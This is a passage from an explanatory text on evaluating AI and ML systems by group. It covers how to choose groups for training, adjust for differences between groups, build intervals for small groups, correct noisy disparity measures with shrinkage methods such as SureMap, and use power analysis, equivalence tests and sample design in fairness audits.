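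*DRoP* (2024) tests ways of discarding training data. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell rapidly as the researchers discarded more images, partly because the average weighted each group by its share of the training data, which gave the common groups most of the weight. The researchers therefore also reported the fraction of test images that the model classified correctly. "Average accuracy" on Waterbirds can mean either measure, depending on the paper.

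### Choosing groups for training

Worst-group training requires the developer to define the groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, found that whether the training helps can depend on how the groups are defined. They tested four bias-reduction methods on four image and text datasets, using many different groupings.

In one of their datasets, a model has to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The researchers selected training images so that pacemakers were a misleading clue to the right answer. The clue worked for 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of those of the other. In the test images, pacemakers had no relation to the disease. The other three datasets had the same structure, with a misleading clue that was more reliable in one group than in another.

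With ordinary training, accuracy differed between the sexes by 11.6 points on images with the same bias as the training set. Across the datasets and methods, weighting groups equally by the attribute with the visible gap, such as by giving both sexes equal weight in training, lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in another four.

| Grouping used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
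|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The attribute with the visible gap, such as sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| The misleading clue and the right answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The table gives accuracies and gaps for groups such as men and women, averaged over the datasets and the two methods that reweight training examples. Grouping by sex did slightly worse than doing nothing, though the difference is well within the variation between runs. Grouping by pacemaker and disease cut the gap from 6.4 points to 3.2, even though that grouping didn't use sex.

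Reweighting men and women leaves the images within each group unchanged, so pacemakers remain just as good a clue to disease. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and disease makes the clue useless. Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each grouping could bring the training mix to the test mix, and this correlated closely with model performance.

Splitting every group in two had little effect on the results because each original group keeps its share of the total weight when all groups are split into the same number of parts. Splitting only one group changes the unweighted average much more because it increases that group's share.

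The experiments cover only one cause of bias, which the researchers knew because they had created it. Developers usually don't know the cause of a gap, but the results are still a good reason to look for it before choosing groups for training. They are also a good reason to keep measuring the gap between the groups people care about, even if training uses different groups.

### Why equal scores are an unreliable sign of fairness

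All the measures so far compare group scores directly. Pfohl and colleagues argue that even a perfect comparison can mislead, because the best possible model will usually score differently in different groups.

Suppose a model predicts whether patients will develop a disease. Patients with a clear result have a 10% risk, and those with an unclear result have a 40% risk. The best prediction for both groups is that they will stay healthy, which is right for 90% of the clear cases and 60% of the unclear ones.

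| | Clear cases | Unclear cases | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 84% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 60% | 72% |

The best model has a 12-point gap in accuracy between the two groups. A model with 72% accuracy in both groups would look fairer, but it would make 12 avoidable errors for every 100 people in group 1. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the gap, because the patients' results don't contain enough information to predict the disease any better.

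#### What causes the difference

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs (diagrams of which variables affect which) to work out when to expect a difference in scores. They distinguish four simple ways groups can differ.

| Setting | How the groups differ | What can explain a difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Patients have different features, but the same features mean the same risk | The features |
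| Outcome shift | Patients have the same features, but the same features mean a different risk | The risk score of the best model that knows each patient's group |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both | Whether the patient has the disease, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different in each group | The risk score of the best model that knows each patient's group |

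Even the best possible model does not guarantee equal scores in any of these settings. The example above is a covariate shift because a clear result means the same thing in both groups and only the number of clear results differs.

#### The weighted comparison

They propose a comparison that controls for such differences. The evaluator chooses a variable $V$ that might explain the gap, such as the patient's features, and weights the whole population so that it has the same mix of $V$ as group $a$. The statistic is

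$$T_a = \text{score of group } a - \text{score of the population weighted to match group } a$$

Each person's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with their value of $V$ belongs to group $a$. This weighting is a form of standardisation, with the group's own mix of $V$ as the standard. If $T_a$ is zero, the mix of $V$ accounts for the group's score.

Suppose the two groups in the example are the same size. The population's accuracy is then 78%, and group 2 is 6 points below it. After weighting, the population is 40% clear cases and 60% unclear cases, and its accuracy is 72%, the same as group 2's. $T_2$ is therefore zero, and the difference in the share of clear cases explains the whole gap.

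Comparing a group with the whole population can understate a real problem when the group makes up much of that population. Suppose the model's accuracy on unclear cases is 60% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, which lowers group 2's overall accuracy to 66%. Three quarters of all unclear cases come from group 2, so the population's accuracy on them is 52.5% and its weighted score is 67.5%. $T_2$ is only −1.5 points, although the model is 10 points less accurate on unclear cases in group 2 than on similar patients in group 1. Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, but it can produce very large weights for types of patient that are rare in one group. Pfohl and colleagues chose the population comparison because its weights stay between zero and one.

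A test of the method used census data from California. When models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, differences in recorded features such as occupation and education explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. These differences explained less of the variation when models predicted who had public health insurance. For that task, adding race or ethnicity as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same features were related to coverage differently in different groups.

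#### Limits of the comparison

$T_2$ can be zero even when the model is poor. If the model guessed at random on every unclear case, it would be 50% accurate on them in both groups, and $T_2$ would still be zero. Group 2 would suffer more from these errors because it has three times as many unclear cases. The developers might have avoided this by collecting more data on such cases.

Explaining a gap doesn't justify it. Group 2 may have more unclear results because its members get worse medical tests. Controlling for test results would then hide a disadvantage that the evaluator should report. Pfohl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where accurate predictions for every group serve fairness, and they recommend using the weighted comparison alongside ordinary group scores.

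Selection bias is harder to deal with, because the missing people may differ from those in the data. In one simulation, the data include half of the positive cases from one group and a quarter from the other, but 80% of the negative cases from both. Suppose 100 similar patients in each group have a true risk of 40%. The data would contain 20 sick and 48 healthy patients from the first group, an apparent risk of 29%, and 10 sick and 48 healthy patients from the second, an apparent risk of 17%.

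A model that fits these data perfectly will underestimate the risk in both groups, and by more in the second. Yet its predictions will match the observed outcomes in each group, and a weighted comparison that controls for predicted risk will also show no error. If selection depends only on group membership and features the model uses, the best model's predictions remain correct for the target population. If selection also depends on the outcome, an evaluator needs information from outside the dataset, such as independent figures on how common the disease is in each group.

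## Scoring small groups without being misled by noise

Scoring groups separately can reveal a failure hidden by the pooled score, but each group's score is based on fewer cases. In the three-group example, group C's accuracy of 60% comes from 50 cases. If the system's true accuracy on such cases is 60%, its score on another 50 could easily be 54% or 66%.

The standard error of a group's accuracy measures this chance variation:

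$$\text{SE}_g = \sqrt{\frac{s_g(1-s_g)}{n_g}}$$

The standard error of a group's score shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. In the example, it is 0.8 points for group A, 2.9 for group B and 6.9 for group C. The pooled score has a standard error of 0.8 points, while the unweighted average has one of 2.5 points because it gives a third of the weight to group C's noisy score.

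Groups become small quickly when evaluators combine attributes. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and colleagues use a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, 8 have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25.

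### Small groups at both ends of a ranking

The most extreme scores tend to come from the smallest groups, even when size has nothing to do with performance. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, gives the example of kidney cancer rates in US counties. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, so the low rates are not good evidence that country life is healthy. In a county of 100 people, a single death moves the rate from one of the lowest in the country to one of the highest.

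Wainer and a colleague also found that the smallest schools were overrepresented among both the highest and lowest scorers when they examined fifth-grade test scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The 50 smallest schools, 3% of the total, included six of the 50 highest-scoring schools, four times as many as chance would predict, and nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. There was no overall relation between size and score. Supporters of small schools used the kind of evidence that looks only at top scorers, and the Gates Foundation and others paid for large schools to be split up.

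Andrew Gelman's blog (2005) quotes a similar case from North Carolina, which rewarded schools for improving their results. The smallest tenth of schools won the highest honours 27% of the time and the largest tenth about 1% of the time, but the worst schools were also small.

People can make the same mistake when they read a ranking of languages or hospitals by an AI system's accuracy. Someone may conclude that the system neglects small groups after looking only at the bottom of the list, or that it favours them after looking only at the top.

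### Intervals for a group's score

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a score is. The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

$$s_g \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_g(1-s_g)}{n_g}}$$

A 95% interval computed from the estimated standard error works well for large groups and badly for small ones. If a system gets all 10 cases in a group right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A system with a true accuracy of 90% gets 10 out of 10 about 35% of the time, so the interval contains its true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

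The Wilson interval is a better choice. With $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{s_g + \dfrac{z^2}{2n_g} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{s_g(1-s_g)}{n_g} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n_g^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n_g}}$$

For a group with 10 right answers out of 10, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. When a group's true accuracy is 90%, an interval based on 10 questions contains that value 93% of the time. The next table compares the intervals for a group that scores 90%.

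| Cases in the group | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Width of Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.4% to 108.6% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 38.6 points |
| 20 | 76.9% to 103.1% | 69.9% to 97.2% | 27.3 points |
| 50 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 17.0 points |
| 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% | 11.9 points |
| 400 | 87.1% to 92.9% | 86.7% to 92.6% | 5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% | 3.7 points |

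The two intervals are about equally wide, but the Wilson interval extends further below the score and never goes above 100%. For group C, which got 30 out of 50 right, the Wilson interval runs from 46% to 72%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual interval for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test cases, also perform poorly. One reason is that when a model gets all 10 answers right, every resample also scores 100%. Other standard intervals and Bayesian ones were much more reliable.

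#### How many cases really count

All these formulas assume independent cases. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a speech recognition dataset with 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. If the error rates of two recordings by the same speaker had a correlation of just 0.1, the dataset would be as informative as about 860 independent recordings. When they treated the recordings as independent, the data seemed to show an effect of particular combinations of race and gender, beyond the separate effects of each. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings first, though the separate effects remained.

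Recall is calculated only from the positive cases, so in a group of 300 patients of whom 10% are ill, the estimate rests on 30 people. Estimates from so few cases can also change only in steps, as *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) points out for several metrics. With 10 positive cases, recall can be 80% or 90% but nothing in between.

Some metrics are systematically higher in small groups, as well as noisier. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns that standard measures of calibration error have this bias. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and correctly gives everyone a 20% risk. The observed rate will differ from 20% by 9.7 points on average in a group of 10 people, but by only about 1 point in a group of 1,000. The model will therefore look far worse calibrated for the smaller group.

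An interval also can't correct wrong marks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics tool for small AI tests, warns against analysing raw marks from language models that grade other models' answers. If the grading model is stricter with one dialect, adding cases will only make the false gap between dialects look more certain.

### Why the worst group looks too bad

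Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases. On average, the worst group will score 81.5% and the best 97.0%, a gap of 15.5 points due entirely to sampling noise.

Each group's score is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. But the worst-group score is the lowest of 20 noisy numbers, so it belongs to whichever group was unluckiest. With 500 cases per group, noise would still produce an average gap of about 5 points between the best and worst groups, and with 5,000 the gap would be about 1.6. The gap also grows with the number of groups. With only five groups of 50 cases, it would be about 10 points.

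If the developers retest the worst group on 50 new cases, it will score 90% on average. If they change the system before the retest, they might credit the change with an 8.5-point improvement that would have happened anyway.

The bias is small when one group is truly far behind the others, because that group will come last in nearly every sample. It is large when groups perform similarly, which may be why a new random seed often changed which group came last in Tomar's audit.

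Even the direction of a gap can depend on the sample. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) trained and tested models that predict occupations on samples of different sizes. In most samples, the models were worse at recognising female surgeons than male ones, but in some of the smaller samples the gap was reversed. At the smallest sample size, the models predicted "surgeon" for 41 people in the test data, compared with 903 at the largest. The training data also varied, so some of the change may reflect real differences between the models.

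### Removing the noise from a measure of disparity

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise how much a system's performance varies between groups. The six include the difference and ratio between the best and worst groups, the largest and average distances from the mean, and the variance of the group scores. In simulations with 5,000 people, all six overstated the true disparity, and splitting the people into more groups increased the error.

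This can also distort comparisons between attributes. If performance varies equally by age and by language, but the data have 15 age groups and 40 languages of similar size, performance will appear to vary more by language.

#### The corrected variance

For the variance, Lum and colleagues could calculate the size of the error. Writing $\sigma_g$ for the standard error of group $g$'s score, the average result over many samples is

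$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sigma_g^2$$

The second term is the noise. Their corrected estimator removes it in three steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the observed group scores, dividing by $G-1$.
2. Estimate each group's noise as $s_g(1-s_g)/n_g$, and average these values over the groups.
3. Subtract the average noise from the variance. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.

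Suppose 20 groups of 50 have an average accuracy of 90%, and their scores have a standard deviation of 6 points (a variance of 36). Noise accounts for about 18 of that variance, so the true variance is about 18 and the true standard deviation is about 4.2 points. The statistician William Cochran published this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine medical studies use it to measure how much the studies' results really differ.

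The correction is too small when groups are tiny. On average, $s_g(1-s_g)/n_g$ is $(n_g-1)/n_g$ of the true noise, and for a group of one person it is always zero, because the score is either 0 or 1. Dividing by $n_g - 1$ instead of $n_g$ fixes this for groups of two or more.

#### Correcting twice

To get an interval for the variance, an analyst might resample the people in each group with replacement, recompute the corrected variance, and repeat this many times. Lum and colleagues show that these intervals are too high. The original scores already contain noise from sampling, and resampling adds about as much again, so subtracting the noise once isn't enough. For each resample, with scores $s_g^*$, they subtract the average of

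$$\left(\frac{2}{n_g} - \frac{1}{n_g^2}\right) s_g^*(1-s_g^*)$$

which is nearly twice the original correction. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. They tested it on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. The table shows how often each interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, same true score | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
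| Different sizes, same true score | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Same size, different true scores | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different sizes, different true scores | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

#### A disparity that stopped being significant

Lum and colleagues then applied the method to 1994 census records, training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They measured how much the true positive rate, the fraction of high earners that the model identified, varied across five racial groups and across eight age groups. Without a correction, the intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, which looked like strong evidence of disparity. With the double correction, both intervals included zero.

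This is because the oldest age group had only about 15 people, or 0.1% of the roughly 14,650 in the test set. Only the high earners among them count towards the true positive rate.

The uncorrected result is weak evidence that the groups differ. Noise alone makes the variance of the scores positive in almost any sample, so its interval will almost always exclude zero. But the corrected result doesn't show that the model treated the groups equally, because its interval includes other values besides zero.

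### Borrowing information from other groups

The correction above describes the groups as a whole. An evaluator can improve the estimate for one small group by using the other groups' scores to judge the likely range. The underlying idea, which Wainer calls Kelley's equation, is that the best estimate of a true value lies between the observed value and the average of the group it came from.

#### Simple shrinkage

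Shrinkage pulls each group's score towards a value predicted from other groups, and pulls harder when the group is small. In the simplest version, that value is the average $m$ of all groups:

$$\text{estimate}_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g+\lambda}\, s_g + \frac{\lambda}{n_g+\lambda}\, m$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) uses this weighting to measure how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are in different groups, and leaves $\lambda$ for the user to set. It can also be estimated from the data. The best value is the variance of a single case's mark divided by the true variance between groups, and the corrected estimator supplies that between-group variance.

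In the example with 20 groups, a mark has a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the true variance between groups is 0.0018, so $\lambda$ is 50. If a group gets 35 of its 50 cases right, its raw score is 70% and its estimate is

$$\frac{50}{100}\times 70 + \frac{50}{100}\times 90 = 80\%$$

This is the same as adding 50 imaginary cases to each group, 45 of them right. A group that scored 70% on 10 cases would get an estimate of 86.7%, and one that scored 70% on 500 cases would get 71.8%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related model to steady the scores of benchmark tasks that have few questions.

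If the assumptions hold, the typical error in this example falls from 9.5 points to 3.9 for groups of 10, and from 4.2 to 3.0 for groups of 50. The main assumption is that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect any particular group to differ from the rest.

#### Structured regression

Often there is a reason. If a system does badly on older patients in every racial group, its score for older Hispanic patients should be pulled towards the score for older patients, not towards the overall average. Herlihy and colleagues do this with a regression whose inputs are the group scores, the group sizes and a description of each group:

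1. Calculate each group's score in the ordinary way and estimate its noise. Small groups give poor estimates of their own noise, so the method estimates one variance for all cases and divides it by each group's size.
2. Describe each group with yes-or-no features for its race, its age band and its sex, plus one feature unique to the group. The evaluator can add averages of other properties, such as how often the group's patients had recently been in hospital.
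3. Fit a lasso regression, which predicts scores from the features but penalises large coefficients.
4. Choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and checks it on the rest.

With a penalty strength $c$ and coefficients $\theta_j$, step 3 minimises

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{(\text{predicted score}_g - s_g)^2}{\sigma_g^2} + c\sum_j |\theta_j|$$

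Dividing by $\sigma_g^2$ gives noisy scores less influence. The unique features reproduce every raw score exactly when there is no penalty, and all groups get the same estimate when the penalty is very strong. At penalties between these extremes, a group gets a separate estimate only if its data are strong enough to outweigh the penalty on an extra coefficient.

The researchers treated results from 73,988 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the truth. In each of 20 runs, they drew 5,000 admissions and estimated six metrics for the 32 groups. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should. A competing Bayesian method had even narrower intervals, but they missed the true values too often.

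Simple shrinkage did nearly as well as structured regression, which tended to be slightly better on small groups and slightly worse on large ones. The stronger reasons to use the regression are that it has an established method for computing intervals and that evaluators can use such models to test whether race, for example, still matters after they account for medical history.

Using one variance for all cases makes the interval for a badly served group too narrow, because accuracy varies more from case to case in that group than in a well-served one. In the three-group example, the shared variance would give group C an interval of about 7 points either side of 60%, but the group's own data support an interval of about 14 points either side.

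#### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build a similar pattern into a statistical model. For groups defined by sex and age, they assume that

$$\text{true score}_g = \text{shared part} + \text{sex part} + \text{age part} + \text{part unique to the group}$$

Each part follows a normal distribution with its own spread. If the age part has a large spread, age matters a lot, and groups of the same age inform each other's estimates. If the unique part has a large spread, groups mostly keep their raw scores. The method has three steps:

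1. Calculate the raw group scores, the group sizes and one variance for all cases.
2. For any given set of spreads, calculate the most probable true scores.
3. Choose the spreads that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, which estimates the error of the results without holding back any data. It adds up how far the estimates lie from the raw scores and how closely they would follow random changes in those scores.

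Step 3 penalises estimates that ignore the data and estimates that fit its noise. On diabetes records and on census data, SureMap was significantly more accurate than structured regression, simple shrinkage and the raw scores. On a speech recognition task, it was about as good as simple shrinkage. Most of the gain came from the shared part and the single-attribute parts. Adding parts for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse.

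A second version uses results from other organisations that have tested the same model. They need to share only group averages and sizes, not individual records. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories, using a tenth of the data from each. The group estimates typically had half the error of the raw scores, and were worse in only two places. On each of 20 speech recognition tasks, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

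These tests excluded groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data because their true scores could not be measured reliably. The gains were therefore shown only for more common groups, and a very rare group may not fit the pattern as well. SureMap also assumes roughly normal errors, and it lost its advantage over earlier methods on a metric with many extreme values.

#### When shrinkage hides a failure

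Shrinkage improves estimates on average across groups, but it can make the estimate worse for a group that is truly unusual. Suppose the system's true accuracy is 60% in one of the 20 groups, and the group scores 60% on its 50 cases. Shrinkage with $\lambda = 50$ raises its estimate to 75%. If the developers investigate any group below 70%, they would investigate this one based on its raw score but not based on its shrunken estimate.

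Adding parts for each attribute doesn't help a group whose problem comes from a combination. In the Gender Shades study, IBM's error rates were 0.3% for lighter men, 12.0% for darker men and 7.1% for lighter women. If the effects of skin type and gender simply added up, the rate for darker women would be

$$12.0 + 7.1 - 0.3 = 18.8\%$$

The actual rate was 34.7%. The study included about 270 darker-skinned women, enough for their own data to mostly determine the estimate. If there had been only ten, a method that assumes additive effects would have pulled the estimate a long way towards 18.8%.

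Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is. Herlihy and colleagues' method had the same effect on the speech data, pulling the highest error rates, those of Black men, and the lowest, those of white women, towards the mean.

One safeguard is to look at the raw and shrunken scores together and check any group that doesn't fit the general pattern. In the example, the true scores of groups that follow the pattern have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Noise has the same standard deviation, so these groups' raw scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points. A group that scores 60% is 30 points, or five standard deviations, below the average, so it almost certainly doesn't follow the pattern, and its raw score is a better guide than its shrunken one.

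The choice of method also needs checking. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers have used held-out data to tune a single shrinkage method but not to choose between methods. It proposes tuning and choosing in one procedure, with a model that statistics agencies use to estimate figures for small areas.

### When no gap was found

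Evaluators often test whether a gap between groups is statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would rarely appear by chance if the true scores were equal. A test on a small group will usually miss a moderate gap, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the system treats the groups equally.

The chance that a test detects a gap of a given size is its power. For two groups with about the same accuracy $s$, the smallest gap that a test at the usual 5% level detects 80% of the time is roughly

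$$2.8\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan sample sizes for several fairness metrics, including when groups differ in size. When they do, the size of the smaller group matters most. The table applies the formula to a test set of 1,000 cases and an accuracy of 90%.

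| Cases in each group | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 5.3 points |
| 800 and 200 | 6.6 points |
| 900 and 100 | 8.9 points |
| 950 and 50 | 12.2 points |
| 990 and 10 | 26.7 points |

The formula is only a rough guide for groups as small as 10. With 50 cases in the small group, even an unlimited number in the large one would reduce the smallest detectable gap only from 12.2 to 11.9 points. Adding cases to the small group would reduce it far more.

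#### The KAISEN stress tests

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a fairness audit on synthetic patients, so they knew which disparities existed. They generated 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes or death in hospital, and compared groups defined by each of 15 attributes. For each pair of groups, they measured the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate and kept the larger one. They then reported the largest result for each attribute. The table shows the results for five attributes, averaged over the tasks.

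| Attribute | Largest gap | Positive cases in smallest group | Detectable gap | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27.4 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 9.5 points | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

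The gap by age was larger than the gap by disability, but the disability gap was always significant and the age gap never was. An auditor who reported only significant results would have called age unproblematic, even though the test could reliably detect an age gap only if it was at least three times as large as the one observed. Across the 15 attributes, gap size had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of significant results. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78.

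Roy and colleagues describe 12 of the 15 attributes as underpowered because the observed gap was smaller than the detectable one. This is too pessimistic for some of them, since seven of the 12 had significant gaps in all 16 tasks. The calculation treats both groups as if they were the size of the smallest one, which overstates the detectable gap when the other group is larger.

A second stress test produced false reassurance for a different reason. Part of the audit checks whether a model relies too much on features that stand in for group membership, such as signs of poor access to care. Roy and colleagues built this problem into 48 runs but had the check examine unrelated features. It found no material disparity in 36 runs and identified faulty labels as the cause in the other 12, so it missed the real cause in all 48. The output looked the same as if the right features had been checked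 and found harmless.

Data from real patients can leave the same doubt. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation between groups in the false negative rate, the fraction of readmitted patients that the model missed. But the intervals were very wide, so they concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the groups differed.

#### Testing many groups

Tests can also find gaps that don't exist, and this becomes likely when there are many groups. If 20 groups truly perform alike and an evaluator runs an independent test on each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

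The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value of at most 0.25%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Roy and colleagues use, is less strict. It ranks the $k$ results from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last one whose p-value is at most 5% times its rank divided by $k$. That result and all those ranked before it count as significant. This keeps the expected fraction of false alarms among the flagged gaps below 5%, rather than trying to prevent every false alarm.

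Both corrections make real gaps harder to detect, and small groups already have low statistical power. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, the detectable gap between groups of 950 and 50 cases grows from 12.2 to about 17 points.

#### Equivalence tests

To show that two groups are treated alike, the evaluator needs a different test. An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, which the evaluator sets before seeing the results. The interval for the gap then leads to one of three conclusions:

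- If the whole interval lies within the margin, any gap is negligible.
- If the whole interval lies outside the margin, there is a gap that matters.
- If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the data can't settle the question.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, applied this to their company's product, which recommends whether a health insurer should approve a treatment or send the request to a person. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and set a margin of 5 percentage points.

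| Comparison | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap | Power to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 1.00 |
| Aged 22–50 and over 50 | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 points | 1.00 |
| Lower and higher income | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 points | 0.88 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 points | 0.51 |

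An ordinary significance test detects no gap in any row. The equivalence test supports a stronger conclusion for sex, age and income, where the intervals are well within the margin. The interval for race barely fits. When the researchers adjusted for the insurers' guidelines and for other characteristics such as age, it extended past the margin, reaching 5.5 or 5.7 points in some versions, so they call the result for race inconclusive.

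The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. With error rates of around 6%, a 5-point margin would allow one group to have nearly twice the error rate of another. With a 2-point margin, only the results for sex and age would pass. The comparison by race also puts everyone who isn't white into one group, so it could hide a gap between, say, Black and Asian patients.

Equivalence tests also give developers a reason to collect more data. A small group's interval is usually too wide to fit within the margin, so a developer who wants to claim equal performance has to collect enough cases to narrow it. If an audit only requires that no gap is significant, the easiest way to pass is to have few cases from the groups that might do badly. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness metrics, based on hypothesis tests, that encourage developers to gather more data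 instead.

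## Reporting group results beside the aggregate

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by planning the report before they run the test. The work has five steps:

1. Name the groups, the metric and the target population, and find each group's share of that population.
2. Decide how many cases to collect from each group.
3. Score each group and calculate an interval for its score.
4. Calculate the averages and state the weights behind each one.
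5. Publish the group scores and the averages in one table.

Evaluators have to choose the groups and weights before they see the results, because anyone who already knows the scores could pick the ones that make the system look best.

### Defining the groups and the population

Barocas and colleagues separate confirmatory evaluations, which test a clear hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They consider most well-known evaluations by group exploratory, because a confirmatory one has to account for everything else that affects performance. For example, NIST found that face recognition software failed more often to match photographs of Asian people than those of Black or white people. But the time between the two photographs in each pair also differed by group, which may explain the result. An evaluator who discovers a badly served group by searching the results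 should mark the finding as exploratory and check it on new cases.

The target population has to be specific enough for someone to estimate the group shares, such as "adults referred for a chest X-ray in English hospitals" rather than "patients". The test data must also cover that population. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of UK Biobank, a health study restricted to people aged 40 to 69. Testing a model on its data leaves doubt about how well it works for anyone younger or older. Reweighting can't remove that doubt, because a group with no cases in the test data has no score to weight.

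The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a case. Software can identify a face only after detecting it, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a test on images with detected faces will miss any differences in detection between groups. Suppose the software fails to detect 10% of the faces in one group and correctly identifies 95% of the rest. It correctly identifies 85.5% of all the faces in the group, but a test that includes only detected faces would give a score of 95%.

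### Choosing the sample

Suppose an evaluator can label at most 2,000 cases. Groups A, B and C make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the target population, and the system's accuracy is 80% in each. The evaluator uses stratified sampling, which means fixing the number of cases from each group and then choosing that many at random. The table compares three designs by the size of their 95% intervals, in percentage points.

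| Design | Cases from A, B and C | A | B | C | Gap between A and C | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,800, 160, 40 | ±1.8 | ±6.2 | ±12.4 | ±12.5 | ±1.8 |
| Compromise | 1,200, 400, 400 | ±2.3 | ±3.9 | ±3.9 | ±4.5 | ±2.1 |
| Equal | 667, 667, 666 | ±3.0 | ±3.0 | ±3.0 | ±4.3 | ±2.7 |

Proportional sampling gives the most precise overall score, but group C's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. Equal sampling narrows that range to between 77% and 83% but widens the interval for the overall score by half. The compromise measures the gap between A and C almost as precisely as equal sampling does, and its interval for the overall score is only 0.3 points wider on each side than with proportional sampling. It is the best choice here unless the evaluator cares only about the overall score or only about the gap.

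Without stratified sampling, even the size of group C would depend on chance. A simple random sample of 2,000 people would usually include between 28 and 52 members of the group.

Finding enough people from a small group can cost more than labelling their cases. If existing records show who belongs to group C, the evaluator can select 400 members directly. If the evaluator has to ask people at random, finding 400 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population means asking about 20,000 people.

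Barocas and colleagues compare four sources of evaluation cases: existing datasets, data scraped from the web or elsewhere, records from the place where the system operates, and recruited participants. Records from operation reflect real conditions but may include few people from small groups. Recruitment lets the evaluator find enough people from every group and ask them how they identify, but it is the most expensive and puts an extra burden on members of disadvantaged groups.

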